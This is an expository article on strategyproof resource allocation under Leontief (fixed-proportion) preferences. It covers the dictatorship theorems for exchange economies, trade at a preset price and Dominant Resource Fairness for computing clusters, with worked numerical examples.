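# Strategyproof allocation when people want goods in fixed proportions (Leontief preferences)

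## What does it mean to misreport a preference for fixed proportions?

An agent has Leontief preferences, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, if it can use goods only in fixed proportions, so that more of one good is worth nothing to it unless it also gets more of the others. Computing jobs, for example, need processors and memory together, and many citizens want a city budget to keep several services going at once. In both cases the decision depends on what people say they want, and people may lie if lying gets them more. A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by lying. Under most kinds of preference, strategyproof rules sacrifice much efficiency or fairness. With fixed proportions, some of the best-known conflicts between strategyproofness and these other goals disappear.

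### Spare shoes and idle processors

Shoes are the usual example of goods that people want in fixed proportions. Someone with five left shoes and three right shoes has three pairs, and a sixth left shoe would not make a fourth.

The same arithmetic applies to a computing job. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, consider a user who wants to run many copies of a task that needs 2 processors (CPUs) and 1 gigabyte of memory. Suppose this user gets 5 CPUs and 1.8 gigabytes. The CPUs are enough for 2.5 copies but the memory is enough for only 1.8, so 1.8 copies run (the model allows fractions of a task). These copies use 3.6 CPUs, and the user would be just as happy without the other 1.4.

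In general, let dᵣ be the amount of good r that the agent needs per unit of benefit, and xᵣ the amount it receives. Its Leontief utility is

u(x) = min xᵣ/dᵣ

where the minimum runs over the goods the agent wants, those with dᵣ above zero. For the user above, the two ratios are 5/2 and 1.8/1, and the smaller one counts.

Economists draw such preferences as L-shaped curves. With CPUs on the horizontal axis and memory on the vertical, the bundles that let the user run exactly one copy form an L with its corner at 2 CPUs and 1 gigabyte. One arm runs straight up (more memory, still 2 CPUs) and the other straight to the right (more CPUs, still 1 gigabyte), and the user is indifferent among all points on the curve. The curve for two copies has its corner at 4 CPUs and 2 gigabytes, and all the corners lie on a straight line from the origin. Curves for goods that can replace one another, such as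 apples and oranges, slope downward instead, because more of one makes up for less of the other.

Gutman and Nisan (2012), in *Fair Allocation Without Trade*, describe each corner as the smallest bundle that gives an agent a particular utility. To reach utility t, an agent needs at least t·dᵣ of every good r it wants, and anything above that is surplus. An agent at a corner therefore becomes better off only if it gets more of every good it wants. Many of the proofs in this field use this fact.

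### What an agent reports

Multiplying every dᵣ by the same positive number changes the size of the utility but not the agent's ranking of bundles. Only the proportions affect the ranking, so authors can choose any scale.

When a rule divides goods among agents, the usual way to represent a Leontief preference is a demand vector. For example, in a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory, a task that needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes uses 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory. Dividing both fractions by the larger one gives the demand vector (1/2, 1). The good with entry 1, here memory, is the agent's dominant resource. On this scale, utility is the share of the dominant resource that the agent can actually use.

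For a shared budget, an agent's preference is usually described by its peak, the split the agent likes best. The peak is the demand vector scaled to sum to 1. Dividing (1/2, 1) by its sum, 3/2, gives (1/3, 2/3), so this voter would spend a third of the money on one item and two thirds on the other. Dividing the peak by its largest entry gives (1/2, 1) back, so every lie about a demand vector corresponds to exactly one lie about a peak. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) uses this scale because utility is then 1 when the split equals the agent's peak and 0 when some item the agent wants gets no money.

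Users can also misreport their demands by changing what their jobs consume, since schedulers can infer demands from measured consumption. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, mention a search company that gave users dedicated machines on condition that they kept them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time. To raise their measured usage, users ran loops that did no useful work. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for the "map" and "reduce" stages of data-processing jobs, some users discovered that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the reduce slots.

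### Own bundles and shared budgets

The theory covers two settings. In the private-goods setting, a rule divides the goods and each agent consumes its own bundle, so two agents who want the same proportions compete for the same goods. In the shared-budget setting, a rule picks one split of a fixed sum for everyone, so two agents with the same peak (ideal split) want the same outcome. Idle CPUs in an agent's own bundle do it no harm, but money spent on an unwanted item in a shared budget leaves less for the items the agent wants.

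In the shared-budget case, Leontief utility is a substantive assumption about people's preferences, and it can be disputed. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a donor with $900 who supports charities A, B and C, and a donor with $100 who supports C and D. If each donor cares only about the total that reaches charities she supports, the only efficient outcome is to send all $1,000 to C. If each donor instead judges an outcome by the worst-funded charity on her list, as Leontief utility assumes, that outcome gives both donors zero utility.

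### Efficiency, fairness and welfare

A mechanism, or rule, maps the agents' reports to an outcome. Most of the standards for judging a mechanism are easiest to see in an example that Parkes and colleagues take from the original work on computing clusters. Two users share a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. The memory-heavy user needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes per task, and the CPU-heavy user needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte, so their demand vectors are (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/6).

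An equal split gives each user 4.5 CPUs and 9 gigabytes, so the memory-heavy user runs 2.25 tasks and the CPU-heavy user runs 1.5. If the memory-heavy user then trades 1.5 CPUs for 3 gigabytes, they run 3 tasks and the CPU-heavy user runs 2, so both are better off. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off, so the equal split was not Pareto efficient. After the trade, every CPU is in use, and neither user can run more tasks without taking CPUs from the other.

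The CPU-heavy user still holds 6 gigabytes but uses only 2. A *non-wasteful* rule gives every agent goods exactly in its reported proportions, so it would leave the other 4 unallocated. A non-wasteful rule need not be efficient, because a rule that gives nobody anything is also non-wasteful.

Three standards concern fairness or the willingness to take part:

- A rule has the *sharing incentive* if every agent does at least as well as with an equal share of every good. With n agents that means a utility of at least 1/n, because an equal share contains 1/n of the dominant resource and at least enough of everything else.
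- A rule is *individually rational* if every agent does at least as well as by keeping what it owns. An agent that brought three quarters of the cluster could reach utility 3/4 alone, and a rule that promised it only 1/2 would have the sharing incentive and still fail here. When all agents own equal shares the two standards coincide.
- A rule is *envy-free* if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. With 6 CPUs and 2 gigabytes the memory-heavy user could run half a task, so after the trade it has no reason to envy its neighbour. In a shared budget everybody has the same outcome and the idea has no content.

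A rule is *dictatorial* if one agent always gets its best feasible outcome, whatever the others want. For example, a rule for a shared budget is dictatorial if it always adopts agent 1's peak.

*Social welfare* is the sum of the agents' utilities, where each agent's utility is the share of their dominant resource that they can use. The equal split above yields 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the trade raises it to 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. Adding utilities across people requires a common scale, and this one is a convention. Gutman and Nisan avoid such comparisons and use utility only to rank an agent's own bundles. The *Nash product* multiplies the utilities, so the same trade raises it from 1/4 to 4/9. Doubling one agent's utility doubles the product for every outcome, so the choice of scale doesn't affect how outcomes rank. The *Nash product rule* picks the outcome with the largest product. *Dominant Resource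 Fairness* (DRF) gives all agents an equal share of the good each needs most, and makes that share as large as possible.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, measure a rule's welfare loss by its *fair-ratio*. For each set of demand vectors, they divide the highest welfare that any envy-free allocation with the sharing incentive can reach by the welfare that the rule delivers. The fair-ratio is the largest value of this quotient. A rule with a fair-ratio of 2 may deliver only half the welfare that an allocation with these two fairness properties could reach.

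### Honesty without payments

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. We judge whether an agent does better by its true proportions, not the ones it reported. Game theorists call honesty a dominant strategy under such a rule.

Strategyproofness is a strong demand. A weaker one would ask only that honesty be the best reply to other honest agents, or the best policy on average given some beliefs about them, but each agent would still have to guess how the others will behave. Strategyproofness removes the need to guess, but a single profitable lie, in any combination of reports, disqualifies a rule. This can exclude many rules. Zhou proved in 1991, as Brandt and colleagues recount in their budget paper, that if agents may have any continuous and convex preferences, every strategyproof rule whose possible outcomes span at least two dimensions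 is dictatorial.

*Group-strategyproofness* extends the protection to coalitions. Under the weaker version, no coalition can misreport so that all its members gain. The stronger version also rules out misreports by which some members gain and none lose. For example, if a user could misreport without losing anything and thereby get a friend more memory, the rule would fail the stronger version but might still satisfy the weaker one.

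Truthful reporting would be easier to encourage with payments. The standard method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each agent for the loss that its report imposes on the others. But returning the money would weaken the incentive to report truthfully, so the group has to give it up, as Brandt and colleagues point out in their work on donations. The problems here involve no payments, so a rule can reward honesty only through the goods it allocates. Computer systems usually have no means of trading, as Gutman and Nisan observe, and in other settings law or ethics may forbid it.

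### What a lie can change

Suppose a non-wasteful rule divides private goods. An honest agent with demand vector d receives y·d, the bundle with utility y. If it reports d′ instead, it receives some bundle y′·d′, and its true utility is

y′ × min d′ᵣ/dᵣ

The lie changes the amount, from y to y′, and the mixture, whose effect the second factor measures. That factor can never exceed 1, because dᵣ equals 1 at the agent's true dominant resource and no entry of d′ is larger than 1. The false mixture therefore never helps the agent, so a lie can benefit the agent only by raising the amount.

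Take an agent that truly needs (1/2, 1). If it reports (1, 1/2), the second factor is 1/2, so the agent gains only if the amount more than doubles. If it reports (1, 1), the factor is 1, so the agent gains from any increase in the amount, even though it also gets CPUs it cannot use.

Ghodsi and colleagues give an example in which two users share 100 CPUs and 100 gigabytes, and each needs 1 CPU and 2 gigabytes per task. If both report honestly and split the resources evenly, each runs 25 tasks and half the CPUs are idle. If one user instead claims to need 2 CPUs and 2 gigabytes per task, a scheduler built to keep as much hardware busy as possible favours the liar, whose claimed tasks would use all of both resources. At the extreme, the liar gets the whole cluster and runs 50 real tasks, while the other user runs none.

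When agents share a budget, they don't receive private bundles, so a lie changes the split for everyone. Brandt and colleagues describe two agents with peaks (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) under the independent markets mechanism, a rule designed for people who judge a budget by its distance from their peak. Honest reports produce the split (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The first agent gets all it wants of the second item but only three quarters of what it wants of the first, so its utility is 0.75. If it reports (0.82, 0.18, 0), the split becomes (0.62, 0.18, 0.2) and its utility rises to 0.775, because the lie moves money from an item where it had enough to one where it was short. The other agent's utility rises by the same amount. If the rule had instead cut the second item to 0.14, the first agent would have received only 0.7 of what it wanted of that item, and the lie would have left it worse off.

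## Why do honesty and efficiency conflict for most preferences, and what is different here?

Strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency are each easy to achieve alone. A rule that always splits everything equally ignores the reports, so nobody can gain by lying, but the outcome is usually inefficient. A competitive market is efficient, but its prices depend on what people report, so an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting (a later section gives examples). Economists have looked for rules with both properties since the 1970s, but for two agents and most kinds of preference, only dictatorial rules have both.

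### The theorems for two agents

The theorems concern exchange economies, in which a rule divides fixed amounts of several goods among agents who care only about their own bundles. Leonid Hurwicz proved the first one in 1972. *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa, 2002) restates his theorem that no rule for two agents and two goods is strategyproof, Pareto efficient and individually rational if the agents may have a sufficiently wide range of classical preferences. Classical preferences are continuous, rank more above less, and favour mixtures over extremes.

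Hurwicz's theorem does not cover rules that ignore who owned what. In 1979, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin replaced individual rationality with the much weaker requirement that the rule not be dictatorial, and still found that no strategyproof and efficient rule for two agents met it. Ju (2001) points out in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies* that their result depended on letting agents have discontinuous preferences. Zhou (1990) removed this dependence in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proving that with two agents, any number of goods and classical preferences, every strategyproof and efficient rule is dictatorial. This result is separate from Zhou's theorem about shared outcomes, mentioned earlier. Since these agents always want more, the dictator receives the whole supply.

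Later authors proved the same conclusion for narrower classes of preference. These results are stronger because a rule has fewer possible lies to guard against. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, proved it for two agents with homothetic preferences, which rank two bundles the same way after both are doubled or halved. Schummer also proved it for linear preferences, under which one good replaces another at a constant rate.

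With two goods, four possible linear preferences are enough to make every efficient and strategyproof rule dictatorial, but three are not. Schummer's counterexample has one unit of each good and agents who value good 1 at 1/2, 1 or 2 times as much as good 2. Agent 1 gets good 1 and agent 2 gets good 2 whenever that is efficient, which is when agent 1's reported value is at least as high as agent 2's. Otherwise they get the opposite goods. Agent 1 gets the good it likes less only when both report 1/2, and it can't gain by reporting another value because any higher value also gives it good 1. Similarly, agent 2 gets the good it likes less only when both report 2, and any lower value also gives it good 2. The rule stops being strategyproof if a fourth value, 0.9, is added. When both agents have that value, agent 1 gets good 1 but could get good 2, which it prefers, by reporting 1/2.

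Hashimoto extended the dictatorship result in 2008 to two agents with Cobb–Douglas preferences, who each spend fixed shares of their wealth on each good. Ju had already proved the result for two agents whose preferences have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). This elasticity measures how strongly the proportions an agent wants respond to relative prices. It is 1 for Cobb–Douglas preferences and approaches 0 as preferences approach Leontief. Ju's theorem also covers two people who trade consumption across time, and two who share risks but disagree about the probabilities.

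Ju also found an exception. If two risk-averse people agree on the probabilities and their combined wealth is the same in every state of the world, an equal split is efficient no matter how risk-averse each of them is. A rule that always splits equally is therefore strategyproof, efficient and not dictatorial.

*Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) gives a clear reason for the conflict. Let an agent's utility from amounts x and y of two goods be θ√x + y, where only the agent knows θ. If every agent consumes some of both goods, efficiency determines how the first good is divided, regardless of how the second is divided. The second good then works like money, and strategyproofness requires the rule to distribute it by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves formula. Those payments do not add up to zero, so the rule cannot hand out exactly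 the whole supply, as efficiency requires. The full proof must also cover agents who receive none of one good. For two agents, the conclusion is again dictatorship.

### A proof for two agents and two goods

Economists draw the possible divisions of two goods between two agents as points in a rectangle, the Edgeworth box. Distances from the bottom left corner show agent 1's holdings, and distances from the top right corner show agent 2's. If there are 10 units of each good, the point (7, 2) gives agent 1 7 units of good 1 and 2 units of good 2, and gives agent 2 the remaining 3 and 8. On the diagonal between these two corners, each agent holds equal amounts of the two goods.

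Schummer's proof for homothetic preferences uses a general fact about strategyproof rules. Suppose an agent receives bundle x, and its preference then changes so that every other bundle it ranked no higher than x becomes strictly worse than x. The agent must still receive x. If it instead received a bundle that it used to prefer to x, it could have gained by reporting the new preference earlier. If it received any other bundle, it would now prefer x and could gain by reporting the old preference.

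Now take any strategyproof and efficient rule, and let both agents have homothetic preferences that strictly favour mixtures.

1. If the two agents have the same preference, the efficient divisions are exactly those on the diagonal. From any point off it, both agents would gain by moving to some point on it.
2. The rule picks the same diagonal point d for every preference that the agents might share. Suppose it gave agent 1 the bundle (4, 4) when both had preference R, and (6, 6) when both had preference S. Let agent 1 report a third preference, T, whose indifference curves bend very sharply at the diagonal. By the general fact, agent 1 still gets (4, 4) if agent 2 reports R, and (6, 6) if agent 2 reports S. An agent 2 whose true preference is S therefore gets (4, 4) by telling the truth and (6, 6) by reporting R, so it lies.
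3. Each agent can secure its share of d by copying the other's report. An honest agent must therefore always do at least as well as at d.
4. The point d must be a corner. Suppose instead that it gives (4, 4) to agent 1 and (6, 6) to agent 2. Choose two preferences so different that their efficient divisions lie off the diagonal, except at the corners. The rule picks one of these divisions, say (7, 2) for agent 1 and (3, 8) for agent 2. Schummer then replaces both preferences with nearly linear ones that have a slight kink at the chosen bundles. With these kinks in place, efficiency and an argument like the one in step 2 keep the outcome at (7, 2) and (3, 8). The slope is still free, however. If agent 1 values good 1 at 0.6 of good 2, then (7, 2) is worth about 6.2 to it and (4, 4) about 6.4. It would do better by copying agent 2, which contradicts step 3.

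So d gives everything to one agent. That agent can always get everything by copying the other's report, and a strategyproof rule must give it at least as much when it reports honestly, which makes it a dictator.

### Three or more agents

With three agents, dictatorship is no longer the only possibility. In 1981, Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein found a rule under which agent 3's report decides whether agent 1 or agent 2 receives everything. Agents 1 and 2 cannot influence that choice, and agent 3 always gets nothing, so nobody can gain by lying. The outcome is efficient because the recipient would lose by giving anything up.

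Zhou conjectured that every strategyproof and efficient rule for three or more agents has an agent who never gets anything. Kato and Ohseto (2002), in *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies*, disproved this for four or more agents. Their rule for four agents sorts all possible preferences into two classes, A and B, and places agents 1, 2 and 3 in a ring. An agent in the ring gets everything if the agent before it reports a preference in class B and the other ring member reports one in class A. For example, if agent 1 reports a B preference and agent 3 an A preference, agent 2 gets everything. If no agent in the ring meets this condition, agent 4 gets everything. An agent's own report never affects whether it gets everything, so the rule is strategyproof, and each of the four agents gets everything under some combination of reports.

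*Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents* (Momi, 2013) proves that Zhou's conjecture holds for three agents. It also shows that, with any number of agents, no strategyproof and efficient rule always gives everybody something.

Other theorems for many agents rule out particular kinds of fairness. Serizawa extended Hurwicz's result to any number of agents and goods by showing that no rule is strategyproof, efficient and individually rational if the possible preferences include all homothetic ones. Serizawa and Weymark proved in 2003 that a strategyproof and efficient rule cannot guarantee everyone a minimum amount, however small.

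Momi, like Goswami and colleagues, recovers full dictatorship by adding non-bossiness, the condition that an agent cannot change what others receive without changing what it receives itself. Kato and Ohseto's rule violates this condition because agent 1 can decide who wins while getting nothing either way. Goswami and colleagues also need a continuity condition when there are three or more agents.

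Kato and Ohseto noticed that every known strategyproof and efficient rule gave the whole supply to a single agent, though not always to the same one. They asked whether all such rules must do this. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, proved that they must if there are at least as many goods as agents and preferences are classical. Later work removed the condition on the number of goods.

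### What remains if efficiency is given up

Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, asked which rules are strategyproof when efficiency is not required. Under the rules they found, agents trade in a finite number of proportions fixed in advance. The number of proportions can grow with the number of agents, but the rules remain inefficient even in very large economies.

The simplest version has two agents, two goods and one preset price p, the number of units of good 2 exchanged for one unit of good 1. Let t₁ be the amount of good 1 that agent 1 would most like to sell at this price, and t₂ the amount that agent 2 would most like to buy. A negative number means the agent wants to trade in the other direction. If both numbers are positive, the agents trade the smaller amount. If both are negative, they trade the amount closer to zero, in the other direction. If the signs differ,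 they don't trade. The amount traded is therefore the median of 0, t₁ and t₂.

Agent 1 can produce any trade between 0 and t₂ by changing its report, but no other trade. If it reports honestly, it gets the trade in this range that is closest to its favourite. With convex preferences, its utility falls steadily on either side of the favourite, so it cannot gain by lying. The same argument applies to agent 2. The rule is also individually rational, because trade moves each agent towards its favourite and never past it.

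Trade at a fixed price can stop too early. Suppose agent 1 owns (8, 2), agent 2 owns (2, 8), and the price is fixed at 1, so each agent's goods are worth 10. Both have Cobb–Douglas preferences. Agent 1 wants to spend half its wealth on each good, and agent 2 wants to spend a quarter on good 1 and three quarters on good 2. Agent 1 would like to sell 3 units of good 1, but agent 2 wants to buy only half a unit, so they end at (7.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5).

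At that point agent 1 would still sell a little of good 1 at any price above 1/3, and agent 2 would buy at any price below 1. Both would gain if agent 1 traded another 0.2 units of good 1 for 0.1 units of good 2. A rule could capture this gain by lowering the price once agent 2 stops buying, but agent 2 would then have a reason to stop early.

### The efficient region for fixed proportions

With Leontief preferences, the proof of dictatorship fails at step 1, because an outcome can be efficient even when agents who share a preference are off the diagonal.

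Suppose both agents want 3 units of good 2 for every unit of good 1, and there are still 10 units of each. The agents can use all of good 2 but only 3⅓ units of good 1, so 6⅔ units of good 1 are surplus. Neither agent cares who holds the surplus. If agent 1 has 6 units of good 2, it needs at least 2 units of good 1, but it could hold as many as 8⅔, since agent 2 needs only 1⅓. The efficient divisions therefore form a band across the box, 6⅔ units wide.

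The edges of this band are the agents' kink lines. An agent's kink line starts at its own corner of the box and contains the bundles in exactly its preferred proportions. In general, a division is efficient if it lies on or between the two lines. Between them, both agents are short of the same good, so neither can gain unless the other gives up some of it. On a line, one agent has no surplus, so the other can gain only at its expense. Outside the lines, each agent has a surplus of the good the other is short of, so a small exchange helps both.

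When the two agents want different proportions, the lines are not parallel, and the efficient region is a wedge or a pair of wedges rather than a band. If both want the goods in exactly the proportions of the total supply, both lines lie on the diagonal, and the efficient set is a curve again.

Steps 2 to 4 of the proof fail once the efficient divisions fill a region, because there is no longer a single point d that an agent can always secure by copying the other. For example, a rule can give agent 1 the bundle (5, 5) when both agents want equal amounts and (7.5, 2.5) when both want proportions of 1 to 3, and be efficient both times. The preset-price rule with the endowments above gives these two outcomes at a price of 1.

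### Trade at a preset price

Nicolo (2004), in *Efficiency and truthfulness with Leontief preferences*, proved that strategyproof, efficient and individually rational rules exist when preferences are Leontief. Goswami and colleagues cite preset-price trading, the same rule as before, as the example. The arguments for strategyproofness and individual rationality still hold because, along the line of possible trades, a Leontief agent's utility rises until it holds its preferred proportions and falls afterwards.

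The rule is now also efficient. If the agents trade, they stop when one of them reaches its preferred proportions, so the outcome is on that agent's kink line, which belongs to the efficient region. If they don't trade, the starting point was already in the region, because either one of them already holds its preferred proportions or both want more of the same good.

The endowments are again (8, 2) and (2, 8) and the price is 1, but agent 1 now wants the goods in the proportions 1:1 and agent 2 wants them in the proportions 1:3. After a trade of t units, agent 1 holds (8 − t, 2 + t) and agent 2 holds (2 + t, 8 − t). Agent 1 reaches its proportions when 8 − t = 2 + t, so t₁ = 3. Agent 2 reaches its proportions when 8 − t = 3(2 + t), so t₂ = 0.5. They trade the smaller of the two amounts, 0.5, and end at (7.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5), the same bundles as in the Cobb–Douglas example.

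This time neither can gain further without hurting the other. Agent 1 needs more of good 2, and agent 2 is using all that it holds. Measured as the usable share of the good each needs most, agent 1's utility has risen from 0.2 to 0.25 and agent 2's from 0.6 to 0.75. (Agent 1 needs both goods equally, so either one can serve as its measure.)

Agent 1 would like to trade more, but it can't bring this about by lying:

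- If it claims to want two units of good 2 for each unit of good 1, its reported t₁ rises to 4⅔. The trade is still half a unit, because agent 2 still stops there.
- If it claims to want only one unit of good 2 for every 3.5 units of good 1, t₁ falls to 2/9. Trade stops sooner, and its utility is about 0.22 instead of 0.25.

Agent 2 already gets its favourite trade at this price, so any lie that changes the trade hurts it:

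- If it claims to want equal amounts, both agents trade until they hold (5, 5). Agent 2 can then use only half the supply of good 2, which is less than it could use before trading.
- If it claims to want the proportions 1:3.5, trade stops at 2/9 of a unit and its utility is about 0.67.

The price decides how the agents share the gains. In this example agent 2 always stops first, and the outcomes are as follows:

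| Units of good 2 per unit of good 1 | Units of good 1 sold | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

All three outcomes are efficient. Agent 1 prefers a higher price and agent 2 a lower one, so the price must be set without using their reports. This is possible with Leontief preferences because many different prices lead to efficient outcomes. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, efficiency would require the price to depend on the reports.

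An earlier version of the work, *Nash Implementation in Truthful Strategies, Strategy-Proofness and Efficiency on the Restricted Domain* (Nicolo, 1998), covers generalized Leontief preferences, where utility is the smallest of several increasing functions, one for each good. For example, an agent might need more memory per processor as its jobs grow. Its kink line becomes a rising curve, and the arguments above still work because each trade line crosses the curve only once.

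For two agents and two goods, Nicolo also described all the efficient and individually rational rules that meet a stricter standard of honesty than strategyproofness. This standard also requires that no agent can change the outcome by a misreport that leaves its own utility the same (Nishizaki 2012, *An Equivalence of Secure Implementability and Full Implementability in Truthful Strategies*). Preset-price trading meets it because any change in the amount traded changes both agents' utilities.

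Nicolo's rules hand out all the goods, including those that nobody can use. In the example, agent 1 ends with 7.5 units of good 1 but can use only 2.5, so the rule is efficient but wasteful. Nishizaki notes that a rule cannot both hand out everything and leave nobody with a surplus. Non-wasteful rules can work for any number of agents and goods, and they allow a stronger guarantee called secure implementation, which a later section covers.

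### How close to fixed proportions must preferences be?

Nishizaki describes Leontief preferences as the only exception among the classes studied up to 2012. The exception does not automatically extend to preferences that are only close to Leontief. Schummer's proof for homothetic preferences uses such near-Leontief preferences in step 2 to restrict what the rule can do. Hayashi's *Egalitarian equivalence and implementability imply equal division* (2023) considers rules that leave every agent exactly as well off as with some common reference bundle. It shows that if such a rule is strategyproof and non-bossy, and there are more agents than goods, the rule must divide everything equally. The theorem assumes that more of any good is always better, which excludes Leontief preferences but allows preferences arbitrarily close to them. With exactly Leontief preferences, rules of this kind can also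 be efficient.

These theorems are about exact efficiency, and the loss can be small. In the example, the price is 1 and the final bundles are (7.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5). For CES preferences that lead to the same trade, the inefficiency can be measured by how much agent 2's utility could still rise without hurting agent 1, on a scale where doubling a bundle doubles its utility. It is about 5 per cent with Cobb–Douglas preferences, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, about 3 per cent when the elasticity is 0.1, and 0.3 per cent when it is 0.01. The preset-price rule is strategyproof in all these cases because it needs only convex preferences. If the agents' preferences are only approximately Leontief, the rule is therefore still strategyproof, and in this example it loses little efficiency.

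## Why can nobody gain by lying under Dominant Resource Fairness?

Trade at a preset price is strategyproof and efficient for two agents who want goods in fixed proportions, but a computing cluster may have hundreds of users and several scarce goods. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) for this larger problem. DRF is strategyproof and efficient for any number of agents and goods. It is also envy-free and has the sharing incentive.

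### Sharing a cluster

Cluster schedulers at the time divided each machine into identical slots, for example 14, and gave users equal numbers of them. Each slot had a fixed amount of processor time and memory, which suited few tasks well. In a cluster of 2,000 machines at Facebook in October 2010, most tasks needed about 2 CPUs and 2 gigabytes of memory, but some needed mainly CPU and others mainly memory. Slots that are too large leave hardware idle, while slots that are too small let tasks overload the machine and slow each other down.

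Max-min fairness was already a well-known way to divide a single good. Users who want less than an equal share get what they want, and the others divide the rest equally. If three users share the processors and one wants only 20 per cent of them, the other two get 40 per cent each. Neither can get more by claiming to need 60 or 90 per cent, because any claim above 40 per cent leads to the same division. Ghodsi and colleagues wanted to keep this protection against lying, and the guarantee of an equal share, when users need several goods at once.

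Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) equalises each user's largest share of any good. An alternative, asset fairness, adds up each user's shares of all the goods and equalises the sums. Suppose a cluster has 70 CPUs and 70 gigabytes of memory, user 1 needs 2 CPUs and 2 gigabytes per task, and user 2 needs 1 CPU and 2 gigabytes. Under asset fairness, user 1 runs 15 tasks and user 2 runs 20. User 1 then holds 30 CPUs and 30 gigabytes, about 43 per cent of each, and would do better alone with half the cluster. Under DRF, memory is the largest share for both users (tied with CPUs for user 1), so each gets 35 gigabytes and runs 17.5 tasks.

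### The rule and its formula

Each agent i reports a demand vector dᵢ, whose largest entry is 1. DRF gives every agent the bundle x·dᵢ, with the same number x for all of them, so x is each agent's share of its dominant resource. The agents together then use x times the sum of their demands for each good r, and this cannot exceed the whole supply, which counts as 1. The largest x that satisfies this for every good is

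x = 1 / maxᵣ (Σᵢ dᵢᵣ)

The good with the largest total demand is the one that runs out.

In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory, agent 1 is memory-heavy, with demand vector (1/2, 1), and agent 2 is CPU-heavy, with (1, 1/6). The demands add up to 3/2 for CPUs and 7/6 for memory, so CPUs run out first and each agent's dominant share is x = 1/(3/2) = 2/3. Agent 1 gets a third of the CPUs and two thirds of the memory, which is 3 CPUs and 12 gigabytes, enough for 3 tasks. Agent 2 gets two thirds of the CPUs and a ninth of the memory, which is 6 CPUs and 2 gigabytes, enough for 2 tasks. Four gigabytes stay unallocated.

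A scheduler can reach the same result without solving for x if, whenever it has free resources, it starts a task for the agent with the smallest dominant share. In the example, each task raises agent 1's share by 2/9 and agent 2's by 1/3. If agent 2 goes first, it reaches 1/3. Agent 1 then gets two tasks and reaches 4/9, agent 2 gets its second task and reaches 2/3, and agent 1 gets its third task and also reaches 2/3, at which point all 9 CPUs are in use.

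Parkes and colleagues point out that this rule is a special case of the egalitarian-equivalent rule that Pazner and Schmeidler proposed in 1978, which leaves every agent exactly as well off as it would be with the same reference bundle. Under DRF, the reference bundle contains the fraction x of every good. An agent that held this bundle could use all of the dominant resource in it and would have enough of everything else, so its utility would be x.

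### The proof

Suppose for now that every agent needs some of every good. Agent i's true demand vector is d, but the agent reports d′. The other agents' reports, honest or not, stay the same. The common share changes from x to x′, and agent i receives x′·d′.

If x′ is no larger than x, the lie cannot help. As shown earlier, a false mixture never benefits the liar, so agent i's utility from lying is at most x′, and an honest report would have given it x.

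If x′ is larger than x, consider a good r that runs out when agent i is honest. Agent i then receives whatever the others leave:

1 − x · Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼᵣ

After the lie, all the others' bundles grow in proportion to the common share, so they take more of r. What they leave for agent i is at most

1 − x′ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼᵣ

which is smaller. An honest agent i would have used every unit of its r, so with less of it, its utility is below x.

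The formula for x shows why the second kind of lie backfires. To raise x, agent i must lower the total demand for the good that runs out, and it can change only its own entry in that total. So it must report needing less of that good than it really does, and the rule then gives it too little of that good.

If agent 1 in the cluster reports its needs truthfully, both agents get utility 2/3. If it exaggerates its need for CPUs and reports (1, 1), the demands for CPUs add up to 2 and the common share falls to 1/2. Agent 1 then gets half of each resource, and its share of memory limits its utility to 1/2. If it understates its need for CPUs and reports (1/4, 1), the demands for CPUs add up to only 5/4 and the common share rises to 4/5. Agent 1 then gets 80 per cent of the memory but only a fifth of the CPUs. It needs half the CPUs for utility 1, so its utility is 0.4, while agent 2's rises to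 0.8.

| Agent 1's report (CPUs, memory) | Common share | Agent 1 receives | Agent 1's utility | Tasks it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1/2) | 0.50 | 4.5 CPUs, 4.5 GB | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 4.5 CPUs, 9 GB | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| (3/4, 1) | 0.57 | 3.9 CPUs, 10.3 GB | 0.57 | 2.6 |
| (1/2, 1), the truth | 0.67 | 3 CPUs, 12 GB | 0.67 | 3 |
| (1/4, 1) | 0.80 | 1.8 CPUs, 14.4 GB | 0.40 | 1.8 |
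| (1/10, 1) | 0.86 | 0.8 CPUs, 15.4 GB | 0.17 | 0.8 |

Small lies also fail. If agent 1 reports (c, 1) with c anywhere from 1/6 to 1, CPUs run out first and the common share is 1/(1 + c). When c is above 1/2, agent 1 gets more CPUs than it can use, and its utility is 1/(1 + c), which falls as c rises. When c is below 1/2, it gets too few CPUs, and its utility is 2c/(1 + c), which falls as c falls. Its utility is therefore highest at the honest report, c = 1/2, where both expressions equal 2/3.

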